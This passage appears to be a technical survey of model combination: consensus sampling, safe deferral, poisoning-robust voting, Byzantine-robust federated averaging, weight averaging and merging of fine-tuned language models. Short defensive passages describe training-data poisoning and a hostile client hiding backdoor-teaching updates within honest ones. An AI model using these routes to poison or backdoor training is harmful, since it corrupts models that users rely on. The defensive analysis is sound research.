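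They also applied the two-model rule to small language models, one token at a time. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either member, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.20 for models with 350 million parameters. The average allowance per token, k, was about 7% of the tokens' entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The allowed factor therefore grows exponentially with the length of the text, but the chance of writing a specific text by accident shrinks exponentially about 14 times as fast. This is a crude extrapolation from averages, as the researchers say. The guarantee works for verbatim copying because a safe model would have to produce one specific text by accident. Bad medical advice comes in many forms, and a safe model may produce one of them by accident fairly often, so an exponentially growing factor would make the guarantee useless.

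*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. A user can recover k bits of the training data with each prompt in a fixed series. The two-model rule can also reproduce a work from a single prompt that contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

Rescaling can cause this. Suppose a prompt makes the first model output a memorised text with certainty, while the second gives that text a probability of one in a billion. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is one in a billion for this text and zero for every other text, so rescaling raises this text's probability to one. The definition is still satisfied, with an allowance k of about 30 bits, but the protection has failed. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and five rounds would return the text at most five times in a billion and otherwise abstain.

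Cohen proposes a stronger definition, based on what would happen if the user had a model trained without the work. He proves that differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, satisfies this definition if the data contain no duplicated copyrighted material. He notes that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

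### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes the s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and, for each one, adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it. It then returns the candidate with the largest sum.

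This always gives an answer. The proven limit becomes

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

where ρ is the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The proof in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible because Z is positive and R is large. But (1 − Z)ᴿ is just the old abstention rate, and it is small only if Z is well above 1/R. With Z = 0.0007, as in the punctuation example, it is still 93% after 100 rounds. So the method replaces abstention with an assumption that the models overlap enough, and the proof puts no useful limit on ρ when they don't.

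In the example with outputs A, B and C, all five rounds fail in 3% of runs. Most of the rejected candidates are then C, because the algorithm rejects it so often. If at least four of the five are C, it reaches the final two, and the last step selects it because model 3 gives it a probability of 0.90, the highest in the table. This happens in about a third of the failures and raises the total risk from 1.9% to 2.9%, which is tolerable here. But if the three models have no outputs in common, every candidate has an acceptance probability of zero. Consensus sampling then always abstains, whereas the new method still has to return an output.

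Cui and colleagues report large gains in experiments where they built the safe models' distributions from those of real language models and simulated the unsafe ones by perturbing them. "Safe rate" is the share of all requests that ended with an answer from a safe model.

| | Consensus sampling: safe rate | Consensus sampling: abstained | Reliable version: safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
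| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 67.9% |

Much of the gap comes from counting an abstention as a failure. When consensus sampling did give an answer, it came from a safe model 72% of the time with a safe majority and about 9% of the time under collusion. These figures record which model an answer came from, not whether it was harmful. Consensus sampling can return an unsafe model's answer because the safe models are also likely to produce it. The experiments show that abstention can be very frequent, but they don't show that the new method causes less harm.

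### Deferring to a person

A system can hand the decision to a person instead of refusing or guessing. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove guarantees for a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would when it can't start over after a mistake.

The program keeps a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every possible action. It weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, which is larger when the hypotheses disagree more. For example, suppose one leading hypothesis gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "reject" 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The program then approves with probability 0.5, rejects with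 probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the correct hypothesis started with weight w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is among them, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the program's chance of asking for help tends to zero over time, and that events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the program in charge.

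The bounds in these theorems are weak. The bound on asking for help grows with 1/α³, and the bound on unlikely events falls only with the cube of a logarithm. In the researchers' toy example, a program learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking to roughly 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs, the program asked only about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was about 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a restaurant, and no client left. The method can therefore work far better than its bounds guarantee, although this simulated world was simple and the hypotheses included the true demonstrator by design.

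That last condition is the hardest to meet outside a toy example, because no program has an exact model of a real person on its list. Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the best hypothesis is only approximately right. Setting α is also hard, because it should be well below the starting weight of a hypothesis that nobody can identify in advance. The person must also be available to act at any moment.

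### Voting among models trained on separate data

The untrusted part may be the training data. A developer who collects text or images from the internet can't check every example, and an attacker may have planted some to change how the model behaves. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) limits the effect of such poisoning on classifiers, models that choose one of a fixed set of labels.

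Their method assigns each training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. It trains a separate model on each group and takes the label with the most votes. Adding or removing one example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. That vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result therefore can't change unless the attacker adds or removes more than

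(n₁ − n₂)/2

examples, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Suppose 50 models classify a road sign, 34 vote for "stop" and 11 for the runner-up, "speed limit". Eleven poisoned examples could at worst make the vote 23 to 22, so "stop" still wins. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may belong to a different group, so the same margin covers only five alterations.

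Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this guarantee needs no assumption about independent errors or about how accurate the models are. It also holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. But it ensures only that the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison, and that answer may be wrong.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Tolerating 500 additions takes at least 1,000 models, which leaves each with at most 60 of the 60,000 training digits. Sixty examples are enough to recognise many digits but far too few for photographs. The proof also fails if all the models start from one base model trained on poisoned data, since a single example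 could then change every vote. Most language models that developers fine-tune today start from a shared base model.

### Averaging updates from hostile contributors

Consensus training gives a hostile contributor a more direct way to corrupt the model, because the server averages whatever the clients send. A single hostile, or Byzantine, client can therefore move the average to any value. If four honest clients propose to change a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and a fifth sends −100, the average is −19.2.

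The median of the five values is 1.0, and no single client can push it outside the range of the honest values. Byzantine-robust training therefore replaces the average with the median of each parameter, or with another rule that limits the pull of outliers. This works well if the honest clients have similar data. If they don't, the median can be far from their average even without an attacker. For example, if five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the average is 4 but the median is 0, so the two clients with unusual data have no influence.

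*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) proves that no aggregation rule can always find the best model for the honest clients when clients' data differ. For example, nine clients might have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at 0, while a tenth sends the updates of a client with the loss (x − 10)²/2. If the tenth client is honest, the best shared value is 1. If it is hostile and only pretends to have such data, the best value for the honest clients is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, however many rounds it runs, so it must give the same answer, and in at least one case that answer is off by 0.5 or more.

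In general, let δ be the share of hostile clients and ζ² the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there are losses for which the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least a constant times

δζ²

In the example, δ is 0.1 and, if all ten clients are honest, ζ² is 9. The floor disappears if no client is hostile or if all clients' data are alike. Otherwise it remains, because an honest hospital with unusual data can't be distinguished from a hostile one.

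Karimireddy and colleagues also give a method that comes within a constant factor of this floor, if δ is small enough. In each round the server shuffles the clients' updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. Averaging in pairs halves the variance among honest updates, so the rule is less likely to discard unusual honest updates. But each hostile client also corrupts its partner's update, which can double the share of corrupted inputs to the rule.

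The floor can disappear in one case, when a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients can then be zero at the same point, so they no longer disagree there. Robust training can reach a stationary point exactly in this case, provided that the share of hostile clients is small and the honest gradients don't differ too much during training. The model could still have a backdoor, because an attacker can send updates that stay within the spread of the honest ones and still teach the model to respond to a trigger that appears in no honest client's data.

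## Experiments on averaging the weights of finished networks

Song and Zheng's bound allows more loss the further apart two networks' parameters are, but it is too loose to predict how averaging will affect a real pair. Researchers therefore train pairs of networks, average their parameters and test the result. Most of these experiments use image classifiers or small language models.

### Measuring a loss barrier

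To compare networks A and B, a researcher evaluates a series of networks with parameters

w(t) = (1 − t) × (parameters of A) + t × (parameters of B)

for values of t from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the mean of the losses at its two ends. For the two-valley loss (w² − 1)², the barrier between −1 and 1 is 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

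Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use error rates instead of losses. They test 30 evenly spaced values of t and count a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. They also cite earlier work that found curved paths of nearly constant loss between networks from different random starts. Those paths don't help with averaging, because the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

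A barrier of zero means that averaging does no harm, but not necessarily that it helps. The barrier is never negative, even if the midpoint is better than both ends, because the ends count as part of the line. Song and Zheng subtract the higher of the two networks' losses instead of their mean, which gives a different barrier when the losses are unequal. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at A to 0.6 at B, the barrier is 0.2 when the mean is subtracted and zero when the higher loss is subtracted.

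### Runs that share a start

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random order of examples and random changes to the images. They then measured the barrier between the finished copies. The table shows how much training the copies had to share before the barrier disappeared.

| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
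|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None beyond the random start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a large set of photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies shared only their random starting weights, every network except LeNet did no better than random guessing at the worst point on the line. McMahan and colleagues' success with digit networks that shared only a random start therefore seems to depend on how small and easy that problem was.

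Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which alone could explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of two networks a full training run after the split, however late it came. The barriers were the same, so the result depends on the state of the network when the copies split. The percentages for the ImageNet networks come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed more shared training to avoid a barrier, and Inception-v3 still had one at the latest split tested.

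Fine-tuned models share far more than 20% of their training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet model on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same images, and some weighted averages of the two were slightly better than either model. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights.

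Fine-tuned pairs were also closer together, but distance doesn't fully explain the barrier between networks trained from scratch. On clip art, the parameters of two networks were 822 apart when trained from scratch and 178 apart when fine-tuned. On X-rays, the distances were 255 and 200. Song and Zheng's bound grows with the square of the distance, so with the same smoothness constant it would be 21 times larger for the scratch pair on clip art but only 1.6 times larger on X-rays. Yet the scratch pairs had a barrier on X-rays too.

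A shared base model doesn't always prevent barriers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one base, on tasks such as recognising paraphrases and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, ended up in a small number of separate valleys. Models in the same valley tended to behave alike on unfamiliar kinds of text, so a barrier can indicate that two models have learned different ways of solving the task.

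### Matching hidden units

Separately initialised networks may compute similar things with their units in different orders, like the two swapped networks in the first section. A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings, and a network with L such layers has (n!)ᴸ. Three layers of 512 units have about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that these orderings account for the barriers. They proposed that if networks are wide enough and learn the same task, most of the solutions that training finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them.

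Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed a fast way to look for such an ordering. Their main method uses only the weights:

1. Pick a hidden layer at random.
2. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score multiplies the two units' weights slot by slot and adds up the products, for both incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total score, and reorder B's units to follow it.
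4. Repeat with the other layers until no reordering raises the total.
5. Average A with the reordered B.

For the swapped networks, unit 1 of A scores −2 with unit 1 of B and 2 with unit 2 of B, so the method pairs it with unit 2 of B, which undoes the swap.

Standard algorithms solve step 3 exactly, but reordering one layer changes the scores in the layers next to it. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best ordering for all layers together is NP-hard once there are at least two hidden layers, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Their method always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but the ordering it finds may not be the best.

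On handwritten digits, matching removed the barrier, and the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 still had a barrier at its normal width, but the barrier fell to zero in much wider versions.

Matching also failed early in training, and the barrier between simple networks shrank only gradually as training went on. This may be a failure of the search, since Ainsworth and colleagues cite work in which an ordering found at the end of training also connected the networks at their random starts. The method may also have missed a better ordering for narrow networks. There are so many orderings to check that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for any realistic network. Its restriction to solutions that training finds is necessary, however, because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions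 that no reordering can connect.

They also tried matching networks trained on different data. One network was trained on 20% of the examples from half of the classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 80% of the examples from the other half. The second network was trained on the rest. After matching, their average had a lower test loss than either network but not a higher accuracy. Its probabilities were better calibrated, which probably explains the lower loss. An ensemble of the two did better still, but took twice as much compute to run.

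Even well-matched units are rarely identical, so averaging them makes their outputs vary less. If two first-layer units have inputs to relu with variance v and the correlation between those inputs is r, averaging the units' weights gives an input with variance v(1 + r)/2. With r = 0.5, a quarter of the variance is lost, and later layers can lose more. *REPAIR* (2022) found that units deep in averaged networks give nearly the same output for every input. It fixes this by rescaling the averaged network's activations so that they vary as much as those in the original networks.

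Combining more than two networks raises another difficulty, because pairwise matchings can conflict. For example, unit 1 of network A may match unit 1 of network B, which matches unit 1 of network C, while comparing A and C directly matches unit 1 of A with unit 2 of C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes finding a separate ordering of units for each pair of networks from finding one ordering per network that works for all pairs at once. Crisostomi avoids such conflicts by aligning all the networks to a common space before averaging them, instead of picking one network as the reference.

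### The proof for wide networks

Song and Zheng describe a proof by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that supports the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks are wide enough and are trained with stochastic gradient descent, they are linearly mode connected with high probability once their units are matched.

Each unit's weights can be treated as a point in space, so two trained networks give two clouds of points with roughly the same distribution. The more units the networks have, the closer each point is to its match in the other cloud, and averaging two nearby points changes little.

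The number of units this takes can be very large. If the points fill a space with d dimensions, the typical gap between partners shrinks like n^(−1/d) when d is above two. Halving the gap then takes 2ᵈ times as many units, which is 8 times for d = 3 and about a million times for d = 20. The guarantee is therefore more plausible for real networks if their units' weights vary along only a few directions.

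Making the networks wider may not always lower the barrier, either. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied relu networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. As the width grows, the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

### Transformers with different random starts

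Reordering units isn't enough for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer decides how much one token should influence another by multiplying a query computed from one token by a key computed from the other. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every product unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both sets. But averaging a network with its sign-reversed copy sets the query and key weights to zero. More generally, a matching change to the keys can undo any invertible transformation of the queries.

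In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) align networks using four kinds of transformation, from simple reorderings to general invertible maps. They report the first linear paths with low or zero loss barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models.

In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) later reported less encouraging results. They trained six-layer GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text from different random starts, then tried plain averaging, alignment by weights and an alignment trained directly to predict the next token. With all three methods, no point on the line between the models had a lower loss than the original models.

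Independently initialised language models at the scale of GPT-2 can therefore be averaged with little damage in favourable cases, but these tests give no evidence that the averaged model is better than the models it was made from. The two papers share two authors and a set of alignment methods, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly states that straight lines between raw parameters usually have barriers, and that accounting for symmetries often removes them. Some new merging methods assume that the models don't have this problem. For example, *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) requires every model to come from the same pre-trained model and to lie in one connected region of low loss.

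### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a base model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the versions instead, and called the result a model soup. A uniform soup averages all of them with equal weights. A greedy soup takes more work:

1. Rank the versions by their accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start with the best version.
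3. Add each of the others in turn, keeping it only if the average's held-out accuracy doesn't fall.

A greedy soup can't do worse than the best single version on the held-out data, whereas a few bad versions can make a uniform soup perform badly. The greedy soup might still do worse than the best single version on new data, because the recipe uses the same held-out examples for every choice. Ainsworth and colleagues credit Wortsman and colleagues with state-of-the-art accuracy on ImageNet from averaging many fine-tuned models.

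A soup is cheaper to run than an ensemble of the same versions, but if the versions are close together, the two should give similar outputs. Let f(w) be a network's output at parameters w, and let w̄ be the average of the versions' parameters. Near w̄,

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + (slope of f at w̄) × (wᵢ − w̄)

The differences wᵢ − w̄ average to zero, so the versions' average output is approximately the soup's output, f(w̄). The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between versions. If the output were w², versions at 1 and 1.2 would have an average output of 1.22, and their soup would output 1.21. Versions at 1 and −1 would have an average output of 1, but their soup would output 0.

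Where the approximation holds, Krogh and Vedelsby's formula applies to soups as well as ensembles. Under squared error, a soup's error is then lower than the average error of its members by about the spread of their predictions. If the members all make the same predictions, averaging them is safe but doesn't reduce the error.

### Learning rate and other training settings

Zhang and colleagues tested how training settings affect the benefit of averaging. They trained a network at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they trained two copies with a falling learning rate, averaged their weights and compared the resulting network with the two copies. The table shows the median gain in test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, except in the last row, which is for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

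| Setting | Gain with less noise | Gain with more noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate: 0.01 or 0.2 | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Batch size: 256 or 16 | Almost none | 1.0 point |
| Momentum: low or 0.9 | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Weight decay: lower values or 0.0005 | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |

The individual networks were about 75% accurate at both learning rates, so test scores alone wouldn't have shown which pair would gain more from averaging.

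The first three settings affect how much random noise there is in the training steps. For a fixed dataset, this noise is roughly proportional to

η / (B(1 − μ))

where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples in a batch and μ the momentum. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. Raising the learning rate reduced the gain for batches of 16 but increased it for batches of 128 or 256. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the gains against the noise instead, the curves lined up. The gain rose with noise up to a point and then fell.

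Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, works less directly. In networks that rescale their activations, multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change its output, so a step of the same size changes the output less when the weights are large. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the steps stay effective. Weight decay made no clear difference in a simple network without this rescaling.

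At low noise, the two copies learned nearly the same features, so averaging them helped little. With more noise, their features differed more and averaging helped more, as the formula for the spread would suggest. Very high noise made training unstable or produced copies that failed to merge.

The timing of the split also mattered. The loss rose between copies that split early but dipped between copies that split late, so the average of two late-splitting copies was better than either one. This fits Frankle and colleagues' results and also shows that averaging can help once the loss barrier has gone.

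Song and Zheng explain successful merging partly by flat minima, where the loss changes little as the parameters move. Zhang and colleagues found that higher learning rates made the loss flatter along the line between networks, even though the individual networks were in sharper minima by a standard measure of curvature. This complicates the explanation, because flatness around each network apparently doesn't determine how the loss changes between them.

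For fine-tuning, they trained the image half of CLIP, a model already trained to connect images and text, on satellite pictures. The gain from averaging was about four times as large at a learning rate of 0.0001 as at 0.000001. But the highest rate also gave the worst individual models, and the best averaged models came from a rate of 0.00003. The settings with the largest gain from averaging therefore don't always produce the best averaged model.

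A small language model trained on simple stories also gained more from averaging at higher learning rates and with more weight decay. Its copies branched from a shared checkpoint, unlike those of the GPT-2-style models that gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran no truly large-scale experiments and had no theory to predict the best noise level, so finding it for a large model still takes trial and error.

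### What a shared start costs

Across these experiments, averaging weights works most reliably when the models share a starting point, but this also makes them less independent. In slides on their conjecture, Entezari and colleagues say the models in a weight-averaged ensemble should behave differently and lie in the same basin. Fine-tuning from one base model makes it easier to keep the models in the same basin but harder to make them behave differently.

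Neyshabur and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models were more likely to get the same images wrong than a fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch were. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the features in an early part of the network scored 0.82 for two models fine-tuned on X-rays and 0.009 for two trained from scratch.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the versions share, and versions fine-tuned from the same base are likely to share some. Each version is the base model plus a change, so their average is the base model plus the average change. If the base has a fault that none of the fine-tuning runs affects, the averaged model has it too. More noise in fine-tuning can make the changes more varied, but every version still starts from the same faulty model.

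Networks with separate random starts avoid this source of shared error, although they may still share faults from their data. So far, researchers have shown gains from averaging the weights of such networks only for some image classifiers. For language models, anyone who needs the independence that majority voting relies on therefore still has to keep the models separate and run each one.

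## Experiments that compare merging methods for fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuned versions of one base model are usually close enough together to average. Plain averaging can still waste much of what they learned, because the changes that help with one task may dilute or cancel those that help with another. Several merging methods try to prevent this by working with task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of its base model:

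τᵢ = wᵢ − w₀

### Four ways to combine task vectors

Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the base model:

w = w₀ + λ(α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ)

Each α sets the weight of one model's changes, and λ scales the combined change. A negative α subtracts a model's changes, which people use to make a model forget something. If every α is 1 and λ is 1/n, the result is the plain average of the n models, called a uniform soup. If λ is 1, the merged model is n times as far from the base as the average is.

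TIES tries to stop changes from cancelling. It has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes in each layer, for example the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the positive and the negative changes separately, and elect the sign with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that have the elected sign and ignore the others.

Suppose fine-tuning changes a parameter by +0.9, −0.2 and +0.3 in three models, and the first step keeps all three changes. The positive changes add up to 1.2 and the negative change has a size of 0.2, so TIES chooses the positive sign. It then averages 0.9 and 0.3 to get 0.6, whereas the plain mean of all three changes is 0.33.

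DARE drops each change that fine-tuning made to a parameter with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is still 0.3. If two models change the same parameter, both changes are kept only 1% of the time, so they rarely interfere. DARE relies on the random errors in individual weights mostly canceling when each unit sums its many inputs. Task arithmetic or TIES then merges the sparse task vectors.

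Fisher-weighted averaging gives a model more say over the parameters that matter most for its task. For each parameter,

w = (F₁w₁ + … + Fₙwₙ) / (F₁ + … + Fₙ)

where Fᵢ is the squared slope of model i's loss, averaged over examples of its task. At the end of training the slopes for different examples roughly cancel, but their squares do not. A large F usually means that the loss rises quickly as the parameter moves. Lu and colleagues derive this kind of rule by treating each task's loss as a quadratic around its own fine-tuned model. In the earlier example of two clients, the losses really were quadratic, so weighting the minima by curvature gives exactly the joint optimum of 10/11. Real losses are only roughly quadratic, and the rule ignores interactions between parameters. It also needs some data from every task.

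The table applies the methods to the same three changes.

| Method | Combined change |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33 |
| Task arithmetic with λ = 1 | 1.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 |
| DARE, then a plain average | 0.33 in expectation, but different on each run |
| Fisher averaging, if F is 1, 10 and 1 | −0.07 |

TIES discards the second model's change here, while Fisher averaging gives it the most weight, because a small change to a sensitive parameter can affect the model's output more than a large change to an insensitive one.

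### Merging checkpoints as people publish them

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged models that other people had fine-tuned and published for their own purposes. They used four base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B (B stands for billion parameters). For each, they took 12 fine-tuned versions (checkpoints) from Hugging Face. The Llama 3.2 3B checkpoints included models for maths, coding and home automation, one trained for safety, and one edited to stop it refusing requests.

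For each base model they drew 15 random groups each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 checkpoints and merged every group, and they also merged all 12. They scored the results on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning. They did not test DARE or Fisher averaging. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tested four newer methods:

- Model Stock moves from the base model toward the average of the checkpoints, and moves less if their task vectors point in different directions.
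- TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of change in each weight matrix and makes those of different models perpendicular.
- Iso-C gives every direction in the combined change the same strength.
- Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak directions after task arithmetic or TIES has combined the changes.

The base models scored 55.3% on average. The table shows how many percentage points the merged models gained or lost.

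| | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

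The individual checkpoints were on average 1.11 points worse than their base model, and only a quarter were better. Yet task arithmetic beat the base model in 88% of the groups of four and in every group of six or more. Hitit and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic is the only method that reliably brings gains. TIES also beat the base model in most groups, but only slightly.

The 15 groups are far from independent tests, because any two groups of ten share at least eight checkpoints. It is safer to count four results, one per base model. With all 12 checkpoints, task arithmetic gained between 0.74 and 1.56 points on each base model, which is decent evidence of a real improvement for these two model families. However, the benchmarks measure general ability, so they can't show whether a merged model still performs well at home automation.

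The study also claims that merging often beats the best single checkpoint, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Merging all 12 checkpoints beat the reference checkpoint by 0.82 to 1.72 points for three of the four base models, and scored 0.58 points below it for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the reference was not the best checkpoint for any of the models. In the same comparison, 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B checkpoints beat it, as did 67% of those for Qwen3 8B and 17% for each Llama model. It is therefore unclear whether merging beat the best checkpoint for the three models where it beat the reference.

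### Task arithmetic as plain averaging

The merging software has a normalisation setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by the total of the α values. Hitit and colleagues left it on and set every α and λ to 1, which makes task arithmetic the same as a uniform soup, the equal average of the checkpoints. The study's main positive result is therefore about uniform soups.

Without normalisation, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. This is expected because, for 12 models, λ = 1 without normalisation is the same as λ = 12 with it, and normalised merges also did badly at λ = 10. The accuracy of normalised merges hardly changed for λ between 0.1 and 1.9.

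Averaging does so little harm because the task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a few exceptions. The average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length has 1/√n of that length, or about 29% for 12 vectors, so the merged model stays close to the base. Averaging shrinks unrelated changes but preserves those that several checkpoints share. This may be why the merged models beat the base when most of the checkpoints didn't, although the study didn't separate shared changes from unrelated ones.

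The same geometry explains why Model Stock did so little. It moves a fraction

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

of the way from the base to the average, where θ is the typical angle between task vectors. If cos θ is 0.01 and n is 12, t is 0.11. Its average gain with 12 models was about an eighth of what full averaging achieved.

TIES discards the changes that would have cancelled, so its combined change is larger. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ, the multiplier applied to this change before it is added to the base model, rose from 0.1 to 1.9. The researchers ran their main tests at 0.1, which leaves the model close to the base. TIES also did well when it kept nearly all changes in the first step, but the researchers rejected that setting because it makes the method almost the same as task arithmetic.

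TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the models several times as far from the base as the other methods did, and the researchers attribute the poor results to this distance. They ran both methods at λ = 1 and report no trials with smaller values, which would have moved the models less far in the same direction and might have done less harm.

### Why earlier tests looked better

Earlier studies usually trained one expert for each of several distinct tasks and measured how much of each expert's skill the merged model kept. A merged model can do well on that measure without beating any expert at its own task. Hitit and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether the merged model was better across the board than the base model and the checkpoints. Much of the earlier work also used small language models such as BERT and T5, or models that connect images and text.

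To test whether merging works better when checkpoints have clearly separated roles, the researchers chose three maths checkpoints and three medical ones for each of the two Qwen3 models. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores in each subject as merging only the three from that subject. The researchers take this as confirmation that unclear and conflicting roles caused the poor results in the main experiment.

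The test can't settle this for plain averaging, because averages of three and of six checkpoints both stay near the base model and would score alike even if the experts had added very little. The result is more informative for TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which move further from the base model. Both were stable on the 8B model, but Iso-C was less stable on the 4B model. A more convincing test would vary only how well the roles were separated, keeping the number of models and the distance from the base the same.

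Results also depend on the test questions. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which the gains of many merging methods shrank or disappeared on questions that required combinations of skills that no source model had. They also describe groups of specialist models that collapse when merged, whatever the method.

### Why gains shrink as more experts join

In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune ten experts from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. LoRA adds a small trainable piece to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They merged the experts with GENOME and Model Swarms, which try many combinations and keep those that do well on validation questions. The table shows GENOME's scores on three benchmarks.

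| Experts merged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Common sense | 64.5 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| General knowledge | 55.3 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |

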